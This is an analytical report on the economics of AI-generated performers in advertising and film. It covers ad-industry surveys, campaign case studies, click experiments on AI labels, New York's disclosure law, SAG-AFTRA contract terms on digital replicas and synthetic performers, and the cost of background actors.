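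The 2025 survey divided its 368 respondents into three groups by spending. Marketing Brew (2025) reports the cutoffs for small and large spenders, and Marketing Dive reports the expectations of all three groups.

| Yearly spending | Share of video ads made with AI, 2025 | Share expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 33% | 45% |
| $10 million to $50 million | 32% | 42% |
| $50 million or more | 28% | 36% |

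Small spenders were slightly ahead, as the cost comparison predicts, and expected to pull further ahead. But a year later the IAB described smaller buyers as slower to adapt, and 96 per cent of them were not satisfied with how much they used AI to make advertisements. More than four in ten wanted better proof that it worked and easier connections to the platforms where they buy advertising. Companies with small budgets may have the most to save but no staff with time to learn the tools.

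The surveys also allow a rough check of buyers' forecasts. In early 2025, buyers expected AI to play a part in 30 per cent of that year's video advertisements and 39 per cent of the next year's. The 2026 survey put the shares at about a quarter for 2025 and about a third for 2026. Buyers had predicted the growth quite well but overestimated the level, even for the year they were already in. The new figure for 2026 may also be too high, because it was another forecast made early in the year. The survey ran from 20 February to 13 March, according to MediaPost's *IAB Highlights Agentic Adoption In Video Ad-Spend Report* (2026). The IAB also counted "ads" in one year and "ad assets" in the next, which may not be quite the same.

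These percentages are weak evidence about performers' work, because the IAB counts any advertisement that a company built or enhanced with AI. A commercial with a human cast and computer-generated snow counts the same as one made without any people. Among companies that used AI to adjust existing advertisements in 2025, 42 per cent made versions for different audiences and 38 per cent changed the visual style.

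Suppose that AI is used in 33 of every 100 advertisements. If a third of those are generated from scratch, half of the generated ones show people, and half of those would otherwise have featured hired performers, then AI has replaced performers in about three of the 100. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, since the IAB publishes none of these proportions.

Enhancement can also reduce an actor's income without replacing her. Under the American union contract, an actor earns an extra session fee for performing scripted alternative lines or scenes. If the company uses software to change the product in her hand or the street behind her, it may get a second version without another performance, and so without paying that fee.

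### Campaigns and their results

Kalshi, an American prediction market, aired an AI-generated commercial during the 2025 NBA Finals. It showed synthetic performers in absurd scenes, including an old man in a cowboy hat and a woman in a pool of eggs. PJ Accetturo, who made the commercial, said it cost about $2,000 and that he generated 300 to 400 clips to get 15 usable ones.

The figure is plausible. Google's Veo 3 model was then listed at 75 cents a second, so 350 eight-second clips would have cost $2,100. Only about 4 per cent of the clips were usable, but the jokes were unrelated, so nobody had to look the same from shot to shot. At the 7 cents a second that Google charged for a newer model in November 2026, the same clips would cost $196. Saving another $1,900 or so would hardly matter to a company buying advertising time during the Finals.

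Kalshi's commercial attracted wide press coverage, partly because it was so cheap to make. A later advertiser could use the same method but would probably get less publicity. Kalshi also saved on performers, but it is unclear whether it would have hired any, since a company in a hurry might have shown a simple animation instead.

McDonald's in the Netherlands had a much worse result. In December 2025 it released a 45-second AI film about everything that goes wrong at Christmas, and withdrew it within days after viewers called it ugly and cynical. The production company said that about ten people had worked on the film for seven weeks and that it had taken more hours than a conventional shoot. The company had a reason to emphasize its effort, and it published no accounts. If its statement is right, McDonald's saved on actors and locations but spent much of that saving on AI artists. It also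 lost the use of the film for most of the season.

Some complaints were about the ad's message that people should hide from Christmas in a McDonald's. A filmed version might have annoyed viewers too, so the withdrawal is imperfect evidence about AI.

In 2024, Coca-Cola used AI to remake its 1995 commercial of red trucks driving through the snow, and it made another AI version in 2025. The company did not publish a budget, but its marketing chief said the work had taken about a month instead of a year and had cost less. The Wall Street Journal reported that around 100 people had worked on the 2025 film and that specialists had generated and refined more than 70,000 clips. If each clip lasted five seconds and cost 40 cents a second, generation alone would have cost $140,000, or about 70 times Kalshi's whole budget.

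Many people online mocked both films. Yet System1, a company that shows advertisements to panels of ordinary viewers, gave the 2024 film 5.9 stars, its highest score. These viewers may not have noticed the AI, or may have enjoyed the familiar trucks and music anyway. The 2025 film featured mostly animals, which avoided unconvincing human faces and meant that the people most likely to lose work were animators, not actors.

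In November 2026 Coca-Cola released "Enjoy Joy", a Christmas campaign showing friends and families doing winter activities. Kelly (2026), in *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign*, describes it as a change of direction after the backlash. The change does not extend to the whole company, as its Fanta brand had released an AI Halloween advertisement a month earlier. Foley (2026), in *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show*, compared that advertisement with the Christmas films. Coca-Cola may be avoiding AI in its most valuable tradition while still using it where a failure would do less damage.

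The new campaign also has separate versions for general and Hispanic audiences in the US, according to Coca-Cola's *It’s Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026). An actor who appears in English and Spanish versions of a union commercial earns two session fees and two sets of payments for use. By the time of the new campaign, generating video cost less than when Coca-Cola made its first AI film, so a forecast based on the price curve would have predicted the opposite decision.

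### Generated fashion models

The German online fashion retailer Zalando said in 2025 that AI had cut the cost of producing images by 90 per cent and the time needed from 6–8 weeks to 3–4 days. It also said that about 70 per cent of its editorial campaign images in the last quarter of 2024 were AI-generated. These figures cover images that set a mood or illustrate a trend, not every product photograph on the site.

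The shorter production time makes it harder to estimate lost work. A six-week shoot is useless for a fashion that lasts a month, so Zalando would never have commissioned some of these images from photographers. Others must have replaced conventional shoots, or the company could not have saved so much. Zalando has not said how many bookings models lost.

In 2025 the Swedish clothing company H&M announced plans for digital replicas of 30 real models, and it published the first images that July. The models own the rights to their replicas, H&M pays them for each use, and they can license the replicas to other brands, including H&M's competitors.

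In the hypothetical fashion shoot, paying the models as usual would raise the cost of the AI images from $7,000 to $14,000. The company would still save $6,000, mainly on the photographer, stylists, make-up artists and studio. H&M's arrangement therefore protects the models in the pictures much better than the crew who used to work with them. It may also hurt less famous models, because a popular model's replica can appear in ten campaigns on the same day.

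### AI presenters and actors in China

China has the most developed market for AI presenters, because many shops there sell through live video, with hosts demonstrating products for hours. In June 2025, digital replicas of the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao and his co-host presented a sales broadcast on a platform owned by the technology company Baidu. Baidu reported sales of 55 million yuan (about $7.7 million) in nearly seven hours, more than Luo had sold in person on the same platform a month earlier.

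That comparison does not show that a replica sells better than its original, because the AI broadcast was longer and attracted curious viewers, and the products may have differed. Luo also lost no income, since the replica worked for him. Lesser-known hosts are more at risk of losing work, because a shop can instead hire a replica of Luo or generate a synthetic host that can broadcast around the clock and takes no commission.

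AI actors are moving from short online dramas into commercials, according to China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026). Li Xiaolong, a young actor and drama student in Shanghai, told the newspaper that even jobs paying a little over 1,000 yuan ($150) a day had become hard to get. A friend had told him that fewer actors were working in Hengdian, one of China's main filming centres, and that some now played costumed characters at tourist attractions.

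Li also mentioned tighter production budgets, which could reduce bookings even without AI. He said producers value the control as well as the price, since they can change an expression by rewriting an instruction instead of filming the scene again. That control could be worth more than the actor's fee in advertising, where a client may ask for a warmer smile after filming has ended.

### Experiments on unlabelled advertisements

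The largest field study, *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), uses still images from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites. In July 2023 Taboola gave its customers a free image generator. Because customers who chose to use it may have differed from those who did not, the study grouped advertisements that one company had created on the same day for the same product and campaign, then compared those with and without AI images within each group. There were 1,186 groups, containing 4,633 advertisements from 202 companies.

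In the raw totals, people clicked on 0.76 per cent of the AI advertisements they saw and 0.65 per cent of the others, a lead of about 17 per cent for AI. Within the matched groups, the lead disappeared, and the best estimate was that AI images got 4 per cent fewer clicks, with a margin of error from about 13 per cent fewer to 6 per cent more. The company in the invented example, which had a $3 million media budget and a limit of 5 per cent, would want a narrower range.

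The researchers also asked five people to judge whether each image looked human-made or AI-generated. They scaled the answers from 0, definitely human-made, to 1, definitely AI-generated, and estimated

log-odds of a click = 0.287 × A − 0.174 × L − 0.518 × A × L + other factors

Here A is 1 for an AI image and 0 for a human-made one, and L is how artificial the image looks. When an AI image and a human-made one look equally artificial, the AI image gets about 33 per cent more clicks if L is 0, the same number if L is about 0.55, and about 21 per cent fewer if L is 1.

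Companies did not assign the artificial look at random, however, so an image with garish colours may fail because people suspect AI or because it is ugly. The images also came from Stable Diffusion 2, which is crude by today's standards. Raters already thought 47 per cent of its images were likely or definitely human-made, and newer generators would probably fool them more often. If so, the average result for unlabelled AI images should have improved since 2023.

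In another experiment, researchers at New York University and Emory University showed advertisements on websites and apps through Google's display network. Advertisements generated entirely by AI got 19 per cent more clicks than those made by human experts, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. Using AI to change the background or a face in a human-made advertisement brought no improvement. The researchers attribute this to the software having to work around the existing design, which makes the result look less realistic.

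The test was much smaller than the Taboola study. DataIads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* (2025), a software company's blog post, reports 105,999 views in total. If four versions split the views equally and viewers clicked at Taboola's average rate of 0.71 per cent, each version would have received about 190 clicks, and chance could produce a 20 per cent difference. The Google advertisements may have attracted more clicks than that, but the 19 per cent figure is probably less reliable than Taboola's finding of no average difference.

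Video has had fewer field tests. Zaino reports in *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* that Kumar and Kapoor sent WhatsApp advertisements to more than 21,000 customers of an Indian shop. Some customers received a video in which an AI presenter spoke a personalised message. These videos got 9.4 per cent more clicks than a personalised image and 6.5 per cent more than a generic video.

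A shop could not have hired a person to record these personalized videos, because a one-minute message for each of 7,000 customers would require nearly 117 hours of finished speech. The videos are therefore output expansion, although the shop might have hired an actor for the general video they replaced. Each customer saw only one advertisement, and some may have clicked because a video tailored to their purchases was new to them.

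### What happens when the advertisement has a label

In the Google experiment, advertisements labelled as AI-made got 31.5 per cent fewer clicks than unlabelled human ones. Combined with the 19 per cent gain, this implies that the label cut clicks on an AI advertisement by about 42 per cent. If people responded to the invented commercial as they did to these banner advertisements, a 19 per cent gain would save $479,000 of the $3 million media budget, while a 31.5 per cent loss would add $1.38 million to it. Either effect would be far larger than that of any change in the price of generated video.

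Labelling advertisements as AI-made may not make them less effective. The research firm MediaScience showed 900 Americans video advertisements with one of four kinds of label or none, and found no significant drop in how much viewers liked the advertisement, what they thought of the brand or whether they chose it. Winslow, in *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*, reports that a text label shown throughout raised awareness of the AI by 36 per cent, so at least some viewers noticed the label.

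With five equal groups of 180 people, though, the experiment could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points in the share who chose a brand. MediaScience also developed an AI video platform, so it has a reason to welcome the result. Its respondents had agreed to watch, while someone scrolling past a banner can ignore the ad because of the label.

Eight studies by Patil and Rice, published in June 2026, support the view that AI labels make advertisements less effective. Disclosure reduced the click rate by 2.23 percentage points, according to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, because people assumed that little effort had gone into the advertisement and that the product was therefore poor. The loss was larger for handmade goods and smaller where the company advertised the efficiency of its machines. The size of the effect is hard to apply to other advertising, since the average click rate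 on Taboola was only 0.71 per cent.

The wording of a label may also matter, and companies that replace every performer have the least reassuring explanation to offer. In a small Swedish student study described by MediaCat, people aged 18 to 30 trusted the label "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than "fully AI-generated". *More Than Saying "It's AI"*, by Le, Khan and colleagues, found that people liked an advertisement more when they felt it had explained clearly what the AI did.

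### Why clicks and opinions disagree

People say they dislike AI advertising much more than their clicks suggest. In a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, 73 per cent of American adults under 30 said it was unacceptable for businesses to use AI to create people or voices for advertisements, according to EMARKETER's *Gen Z’s AI ad skepticism puts brand authenticity under the microscope*. Advertising executives seem to underestimate this dislike. In a survey by the IAB and Sonata Insights, 82 per cent of executives thought young consumers felt positive about AI advertisements, but only 45 per cent of those consumers did, according to MarketingProfs.

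Part of the difference is that survey respondents know AI made the advertisement, while most viewers of an unlabelled one have to guess. People asked about AI advertising in general may also picture the worst examples they have seen, because they did not recognise the best ones as AI-made.

Clicks also reflect the behaviour of very few viewers. If seven in a thousand people who see an advertisement click on it, an eighth click is a 14 per cent improvement, whatever the other 992 think. Suppose a million people see it and each click is worth $1. A 19 per cent improvement on Taboola's rate would add about 1,350 clicks, worth $1,350. If one viewer in a hundred thought less of the company and later spent 50 cents less with it, the company would lose $5,000, but the click data would still show an improvement.

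This matters most to companies such as Coca-Cola, which advertise to keep people fond of a brand and rarely expect clicks. A shop that sells phone cases to strangers has less reputation to lose and can reasonably choose its ads by how many clicks they get.

Surveys may exaggerate consumers' aversion to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people, found that consumers' responses to AI were on average 0.21 standard deviations less favourable than their responses to humans. This effect is small. A randomly chosen person who dealt with a human would give a better rating than one who dealt with AI about 56 per cent of the time. The aversion was weaker in realistic settings and had nearly vanished in the most recent studies, particularly for judgements of competence. But these studies covered many uses of AI, and a viewer can think a synthetic actor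 competent and still object to it.

### New York's disclosure law

Since 9 June 2026, New York has required anyone who makes an advertisement for goods or services to conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they actually know is in it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 11 December 2025, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). The duty applies even if the advertisement misleads nobody, as Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) notes.

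The law covers any company whose advertisements reach people in New York, wherever it is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026). A national advertiser will probably find it easier to label a commercial everywhere than to make a separate version for New York. No other state had such a law when New York's took effect, though California was considering one. The European Union has its own labelling requirement.

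Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated “Synthetic Performers”* lists exceptions for audio-only advertisements and for cases in which AI only translates a human performer's speech. A trailer for a film or game also needs no label if it uses the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself. The law does not prescribe wording, so a company can choose the kind of explanation that Le and colleagues found more persuasive.

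The law also does not cover generated performers who are recognisable as real people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026). An advertiser who uses a replica of a known model therefore needs her consent but does not need this label. An advertisement with only animals, such as Coca-Cola's in 2025, requires neither consent nor the label. The law makes an invented model less attractive to advertisers than a licensed replica or a real model, whereas Mexico's new rules favour anonymous voices.

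The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, and neither performers nor viewers can sue under the law. A single penalty is tiny compared with a $3 million media budget. If a label reduced clicks by 31.5 per cent, a company that cared only about money might risk the fine, unless the state counted every showing as a separate violation. Companies may therefore comply largely to avoid the embarrassment of being caught. After only six months, it is hard to estimate how often the state will impose a penalty.

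### The American actors' contract

The commercials contract between SAG-AFTRA and the advertising industry affects the price of synthetic performers more directly. Members approved the three-year contract in 2025 with 96.9 per cent of the vote. A company needs a performer's consent to create a digital replica and again to use it, and must give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. It also needs consent to train AI on performers' work, a right that German dubbing actors are still trying to secure from Netflix.

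Advertisers pay slightly more for an actor's digital replica than for the actor in person. According to *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* (Marcus, Isselin and Faro, 2025), an actor whose replica gives a performance she would otherwise have given in person receives 1.5 session fees instead of one, plus the usual payments for use. With an $850 session fee and a year of streaming, the actor costs $12,350 and her replica $12,875, including pension and health contributions. The advertiser can still save on travel and filming, but not by paying the actor less.

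When a synthetic performer appears on screen with at least one human in a principal role, the company must pay 1.5 session fees and contribute to the union's pension and health plans. The summary by Marcus and colleagues, who negotiated for the advertisers, is ambiguous about whether the company also pays the fees for use or only the contributions calculated on them. The synthetic performer would cost about $13,000 or more with the fees for use and less than $4,000 without them. SAG-AFTRA says the contract removes the economic advantages of using synthetic performers, which fits only the higher figure.

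If every performer is synthetic, none of these rates applies. The company and the union must negotiate in good faith over what contribution, "if any", the company will make to the plans. Companies that have not signed the contract owe nothing in either case.

On the higher figure, an advertiser with two human actors would save nothing on its cast by replacing one of them, because the synthetic performer would cost at least as much as the person. Replacing both might cut the bill from $24,700 to zero, and would remove the need for a location and a camera crew, which the advertiser has to pay for as long as one human actor remains on set.

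## Background actors and synthetic actors in American film and television

Advertisers save the most by replacing the whole cast, but a film producer can save money by replacing only the background actors, or extras. Extras play the diners, commuters and football fans whom the audience barely notices, and the producer pays them by the day.

### What a crowd costs

Since July 2026, a union extra has earned at least $231 for eight hours, compared with $1,283 for a day performer in a named role. Both rates come from the *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) of the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming companies. Extras earn time and a half for the ninth and tenth hours and double time for the next five, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Television/Theatrical Background/Special Ability/Photo-Double/Stand-In Rates and Overtime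 Breakdowns*. A ten-hour day therefore costs $318 in wages and a twelve-hour day $433.

Extras cost more in period dramas. *The 2026 SAG-AFTRA Contract* (Hochfeld, 2026) lists a new $35 payment for extras who arrive with their own period hair or unusual make-up, $21.50 for wearing a corset, and at least three hours' pay for a costume fitting on an earlier day. An extra who qualifies for all three earns $461 for a ten-hour day.

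Union terms apply only to the first 26 extras on a television programme each day, or the first 85 on a film. Beyond that, the producer may hire non-union extras. The producer doesn't have to hire 26 or 85 extras if a scene needs fewer. The table below shows the daily cost of an extra on a hypothetical film. Except for the union wage, the figures are assumptions, including a non-union wage of $20 an hour.

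| Cost per person, ten-hour day | Union | Non-union |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $318 | $220 |
| Payroll taxes, benefits and agency fees | $127 | $55 |
| Meals | $35 | $35 |
| Costume, hair and make-up | $60 | $60 |
| Transport, waiting area and assistants | $40 | $40 |
| Total | $580 | $410 |

A crowd of 500 extras costs about $219,000 a day, and a crowd of 100 costs about $55,000. Most of the roughly $164,000 difference would go to non-union extras, whom the union's contract does not protect.

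### Filling the seats before generative AI

Richard Attenborough filled the funeral scene in *Gandhi* (1982) with about 300,000 people, most of them unpaid volunteers. Few films can attract that many volunteers, so producers have long looked for ways to make a small crowd look large. For the Washington rally in *Forrest Gump* (1994), the crew filmed about 1,500 extras, moved them to another part of the scene and filmed them again, then combined the shots on a computer. *Seabiscuit* (2003) used inflatable dummies in the racecourse stands.

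On the invented film, 100 extras filmed in five positions could pass for 500 and would save $164,000, minus the cost of the extra filming and of combining the shots. That would be substitution if the producer could have afforded all 500. In *Forrest Gump*, the technique was mostly expansion, since nobody was going to hire hundreds of thousands of extras. It may even have created work for the 1,500 extras, because the film might have had a smaller rally without it.

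Stephen Regelous wrote the Massive software for the battles in *The Lord of the Rings*. Each simulated soldier, or agent, has its own set of rules, so animators don't have to animate it by hand. The software continually works out what is in the agent's field of view, such as an enemy three metres away or a slope ahead, and uses the rules to select a suitable movement from a library of motion-capture recordings of performers. Animators vary the agents' height, armour and aggression, run the simulation, and adjust the rules to correct errors, such as large numbers of agents walking off a cliff.

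About 10,000 attackers besiege Helm's Deep in *The Two Towers*, the second *Lord of the Rings* film. Hiring that many extras at $410 each would cost $4.1 million a night, and the battle took months of nights to film. The trilogy still employed around 20,000 extras, so simulating crowds evidently did not remove the need for people near the camera.

Scanning gives each digital figure a real person's appearance. A ring of cameras photographs an extra from every side, and software turns the photographs into a three-dimensional model that an animator can dress and move. Alexandria Rubalcaba, an extra on the Marvel series *WandaVision*, told National Public Radio in 2023 that the production had scanned her and dozens of others without explaining how it would use the scans. That year, viewers mocked the stiff digital spectators in a school gymnasium in Disney's television film *Prom Pact*. A gymnasium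 crowd is small enough to hire, so those figures look much more like substitutes for extras than the army at Helm's Deep does.

### Paying by the day or by the shot

Extras cost money by the day and appear in every shot the crew films that day. Digital people cost money by the shot. If f is the cost of adding them to one shot, S the number of shots and a the daily cost of an extra, then replacing m extras for a day pays only when

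m > S × f / a

If an older digital crowd cost $15,000 a shot, a producer using non-union extras at $410 each would have to replace at least 37 of them to save money. With generative video, an artist can film a few real people and have the software fill the seats behind them. Seven attempts at an eight-second shot cost $22 at Google's price of 40 cents a second, and two days of the artist's time at $600 a day bring the total to $1,222. At that cost, the producer would save money by replacing at least three extras.

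| | One wide shot | Ten shots | Forty shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older digital crowd | 37 people | 366 people | 1,464 people |
| Generated crowd | 3 people | 30 people | 120 people |

A stadium crowd that appears in one wide shot is therefore easy to replace, while a restaurant conversation with forty shots and a dozen diners is still cheaper to film with people. The diners must also look the same from shot to shot, which generated video does not reliably achieve. On these figures, generative AI extends digital crowds from battles to classrooms and courtrooms, where producers used to hire everyone, so it is more likely to replace background actors than Massive was.

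Free video would save only $22 a shot, while halving the artist's time would save $600.

Published costs for real productions are scarce. The closest comparison is a building collapse in the Argentine series *The Eternaut*. Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said in July 2025 that AI had helped finish the shot ten times faster than conventional effects would have, and that the series could not otherwise have afforded it. If the cost of a crowd fell by the same proportion as the production time did, $15,000 would become $1,500, close to the estimate above. The second season of Amazon's biblical drama *House of David*, in late 2025, had more than 350 AI shots, and its creator Jon Erwin has presented the technology as a way to work at a larger scale than the budget would otherwise allow.

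Both accounts describe output expansion, and both come from people with a reason to prefer that description. The accounts may still be accurate for scenes of battles and falling buildings. A producer who generated twenty spectators for a courtroom scene would have little reason to announce it, so the publicly known cases probably overrepresent spectacular scenes.

Producers can also fill a stadium scene by filming the fans at a real match. Under the 2026 contract, the union automatically grants waivers for large crowds going about their normal activities without direction, according to Hochfeld. Unpaid fans, rather than AI, may therefore replace some extras.

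### Separating AI from the fall in Los Angeles production

Extras in Los Angeles have had less work for reasons that have little to do with AI. FilmLA, the office that handles filming permits, counted about 36,800 days of location shooting in 2022, 23,500 in 2024 and 19,700 in 2025. The 36 per cent fall between 2022 and 2024 happened before Google set a price for Veo 2. Strikes stopped most scripted production for months in 2023, streaming companies ordered fewer series, and other states and countries attracted productions with tax credits. FilmLA's count leaves out most work on soundstages and includes commercials and reality shows, but employment also fell. Film and sound recording companies in Los Angeles County had about 142,000 employees at the end of 2022 and about 100,000 two years later.

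The further 16 per cent fall in 2025 coincides with much better video models, so the timing alone cannot rule out AI. But a generated crowd replaces people on a shoot and leaves the shoot itself in place. It should therefore reduce the number of extras per shooting day, which is a better measure than the total. If D is the number of shooting days and b the average number of extras on each, then

extras' days of work = D × b

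If extras' work fell by 25 per cent while shooting days fell by 16 per cent, extras' work per shooting day (b) would fall by about 11 per cent, since 0.75 / 0.84 is 0.89. AI would account for only part of that fall if producers were also choosing scripts with smaller crowds. Payroll companies and casting agencies have the records to calculate b, but there does not seem to be a public series.

Union earnings would be a poor substitute, because the contract has changed which extras are covered. In 2023 the union raised the coverage numbers for West Coast productions to match those on the East Coast, and SAG-AFTRA (2023) projected that this would add 10,700 days of union background work a year. At today's minimum rate, those days are worth about $2.5 million a year. Non-union extras would otherwise have worked many of them, so union earnings could rise even if the crowds on screen stayed the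 same size or shrank.

### The 2023 terms for extras

Scanning extras was one of the most bitterly disputed issues in the 2023 actors' strike. The union said the studios wanted to pay extras for one day, scan them, and use their likenesses forever. The AMPTP denied this and said its proposal covered only the film the extra was hired for.

Under the agreement that ended the strike, a producer must give an extra at least 48 hours' notice and get her consent before making a digital replica. Using the replica also requires her informed consent and usually payment. Time spent on a scan during a working day counts as work, and an extra who comes in only for the scan receives a full day's pay. An hour-long scan during an ordinary shift therefore costs only $29. The stronger protection is a ban on using a replica to avoid hiring an extra or meeting the coverage numbers.

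On the invented film, the producer could not hire 20 union extras and use their replicas to fill the other 65 union places. The rule is harder to apply to the remaining 415 seats, because the union would have to show that the producer would otherwise have hired more people on union terms, even though the contract allowed non-union extras from the 86th onwards.

The 2023 agreement also made extras more expensive. Their minimum rate rose by 11 per cent that November, 4 per cent the next July and 3.5 per cent a year later. With the 2026 increase, it has gone from about $187 to $231, a rise of nearly a quarter, and it will reach $252 in July 2029. These raises make synthetic extras more attractive even if the cost of producing them stays the same, just as harvest wages helped to sell reapers.

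For fully synthetic performers, the 2023 agreement required only that producers notify the union and give it an opportunity to bargain.

### The 2026 agreement

The next contract, which runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, closes several gaps in the rules on replicas, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Software can now build a replica from ordinary footage, so the contract specifies that replicas made without a scan have the same protection as those made with one. A producer who asks to scan someone must have an "articulable business reason" but doesn't have to volunteer it. During a strike, producers may not use a replica if they would need the performer's consent and the performer could refuse to work. If a studio is paid to let an outside company train a public AI system on its films, the studio must notify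 the union and discuss the deal on request, but the clause doesn't guarantee performers any money.

The agreement also expands the rules on AI characters. It defines a "Synthetic" as a generated figure in a role for which the producer has hired no human performer. To qualify, the figure must also clearly appear to be a real person, but not a recognisable one, and must not be voiced by a human.

A producer could get around each part of that definition. A producer who hires a voice actor for a generated face is apparently not using a Synthetic. The same is probably true of one who hires an unknown actor to perform the movements by motion capture, which the 2023 agreement confirmed as union work. In either case somebody gets a job, perhaps at $1,283 a day, but it need not be the well-known actor the film would otherwise have needed. A producer could also argue that a blurred face in a stadium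 crowd is not a "role", in which case the rules on Synthetics would do little to protect extras.

Where the definition does apply, the producers declare that they do not intend to use a Synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. That value is judged against digital replicas as well, so a producer has to explain why a replica of a consenting, paid actor would not be enough. The producer must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. If the union believes a producer has broken these commitments, it can go to an arbitrator and seek damages that may exceed what an actor would have earned.

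Nobody agreed on what "significant additional value" means, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said producers argue, for example, that a scene is too dangerous or physically impossible for a person, or that the character is itself artificial. He thinks many of these arguments fail when synthetic performers are compared with replicas, because a replica can do nearly everything a synthetic performer can.

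The clause is hardest to apply to cost savings. A producer might argue that a synthetic shopkeeper adds value to the film because the $10,000 it saves pays for a better car chase. The union would presumably answer that the clause is meant to stop producers from saving an actor's wages. The wording somewhat favors the union, since the Synthetic itself has to bring the value, but an arbitrator could reasonably side with either.

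### What damages do to the threshold

The union had been expected to ask for a simpler rule, known as the "Tilly Tax", under which a producer would pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them. The two rules affect a producer's costs very differently.

Take a role with ten days' work at the minimum, worth $12,830, that a producer could fill synthetically for $3,000. With the tax, the synthetic version would cost $15,830 and could never save money on the cast. With damages, the producer pays nothing extra unless the union wins. If L is the size of the award, H the actor's pay and K the cost of the synthetic version, the producer saves money on average as long as the chance of losing is below

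q = (H − K) / L

| Damages | Highest chance of losing at which the synthetic is cheaper |
|---|---|
| The actor's pay, $12,830 | 77% |
| Three times her pay, $38,490 | 26% |
| Ten times her pay, $128,300 | 8% |

If damages were limited to the actor's pay, a producer could expect to lose three cases in four and still save money, which is why the open-ended clause matters. The clause also makes the price of video nearly irrelevant. If damages were ten times the actor's pay, even a free synthetic performer would raise the share of cases a producer could lose and still break even to only 10 per cent.

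Damages deter less when a synthetic performer saves the producer more than the cost of the actor. If it also makes a $150,000 day on location unnecessary, the total saving is $159,830, which exceeds the largest award in the table. The producer would then profit from breaking the agreement even after losing in arbitration, unless the arbitrator based the award on the whole saving. The clause leaves room for that, but there is no precedent yet.

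Bargaining and arbitration also take roughly a month, by Crabtree-Ireland's estimate. The delay costs little if the producer starts early, but a producer who has already booked a soundstage at $10,000 a day might lose $200,000 over 20 working days, far more than the actor's pay.

### How the two sides and the critics read it

Crabtree-Ireland calls the uncertainty "itself a deterrent" and expects the rules to keep synthetic performers rare. The studios kept their flexibility and avoided a fixed price for something they say they have not yet done. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the arrangement lets both sides work out the rules on real projects and could lead to firmer terms in the next contract.

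Members ratified the agreement on 4 June with 91.42 per cent of the vote, on a turnout of 19.25 per cent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. In 2023, turnout was 38 per cent and 78 per cent voted in favour. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* reports that critics inside the union consider the standard too vague to hold and expect the studios to test it. They also object to the contract's length, because the union cannot strike over AI until 2030. The studios asked for four years instead of the usual three, and the union agreed once the studios had made the extra year worthwhile, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026).

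If video prices keep halving every 40 months, as they have for Google's best model, they would fall by a little more than half over the contract's four years. At the four-month halving time of Google's cheapest model, they would fall by a factor of about 4,000. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, but the critics' concern is reasonable, because the union may have to enforce its terms after synthetic performers become routine, having negotiated them while studios could still call such performers hypothetical.

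The contract's vagueness could also work against the studios. A producer with only one film may well pay an actor $12,830 rather than risk arbitration. A large studio can afford to lose a test case, and would find out from it what the contract allows. Forecasters will therefore learn more from the first arbitration award than from the contract's wording.

### Whether Tilly Norwood has found work

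Tilly Norwood, the character that gave the rejected tax its name, is the best-known attempt to sell a synthetic performer as an actor. Eline van der Velden, a Dutch actor and comedian who runs the British production company Particle6, created the character. According to Hume's *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?* (2025), it first appeared in July 2025 in *AI Commissioner*, a short film scripted by ChatGPT. Van der Velden's studio had worked through 2,000 versions of the character, The Washington Times (2026) reports, and she paid for the development herself, according to mxdwn's *Tilly Norwood Creator Claims No Funding From BFI Was Used*.

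In late September 2025, van der Velden said that talent agencies were in talks to represent Norwood. Actors protested and the agencies backed away. In March 2026 she told TheWrap that Hollywood directors were working with the character and that audiences would see it act within a couple of months. The next announcement, in July, was for *Misaligned*, a feature starring Norwood that Particle6 is making itself. The film had no release date, director or human cast at that point, according to 10and5, a culture website.

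Tilly Norwood's site, *AI actress*, lists *Misaligned* and a short film as in development. It also lists an audition tape, a music video and keynote appearances, and sells a £15 T-shirt. The keynotes may bring in fees, but no outside producer has publicly hired Norwood for an acting role in the 17 months since the character's debut.

Public hostility is a better explanation than cost. In a survey by the research firm NRG for TheWrap, 56 per cent of people thought AI actors would never match a human performance. An American studio would also have to deal with the union. Cost is unlikely to be the reason because generated video is so cheap, unless van der Velden charges a very high fee.

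Norwood's failure to find work has another explanation, which would apply even if nobody objected. Studios pay stars partly because nobody else can be that star, but a producer who wants a synthetic young woman with brown hair can generate a new one and owe van der Velden nothing. Only Norwood's fame is scarce, and most of it comes from people who don't want Norwood to exist. Its failure to find work is therefore weak evidence about synthetic performers in general, since producers who use them have little reason to hire one from somebody else.

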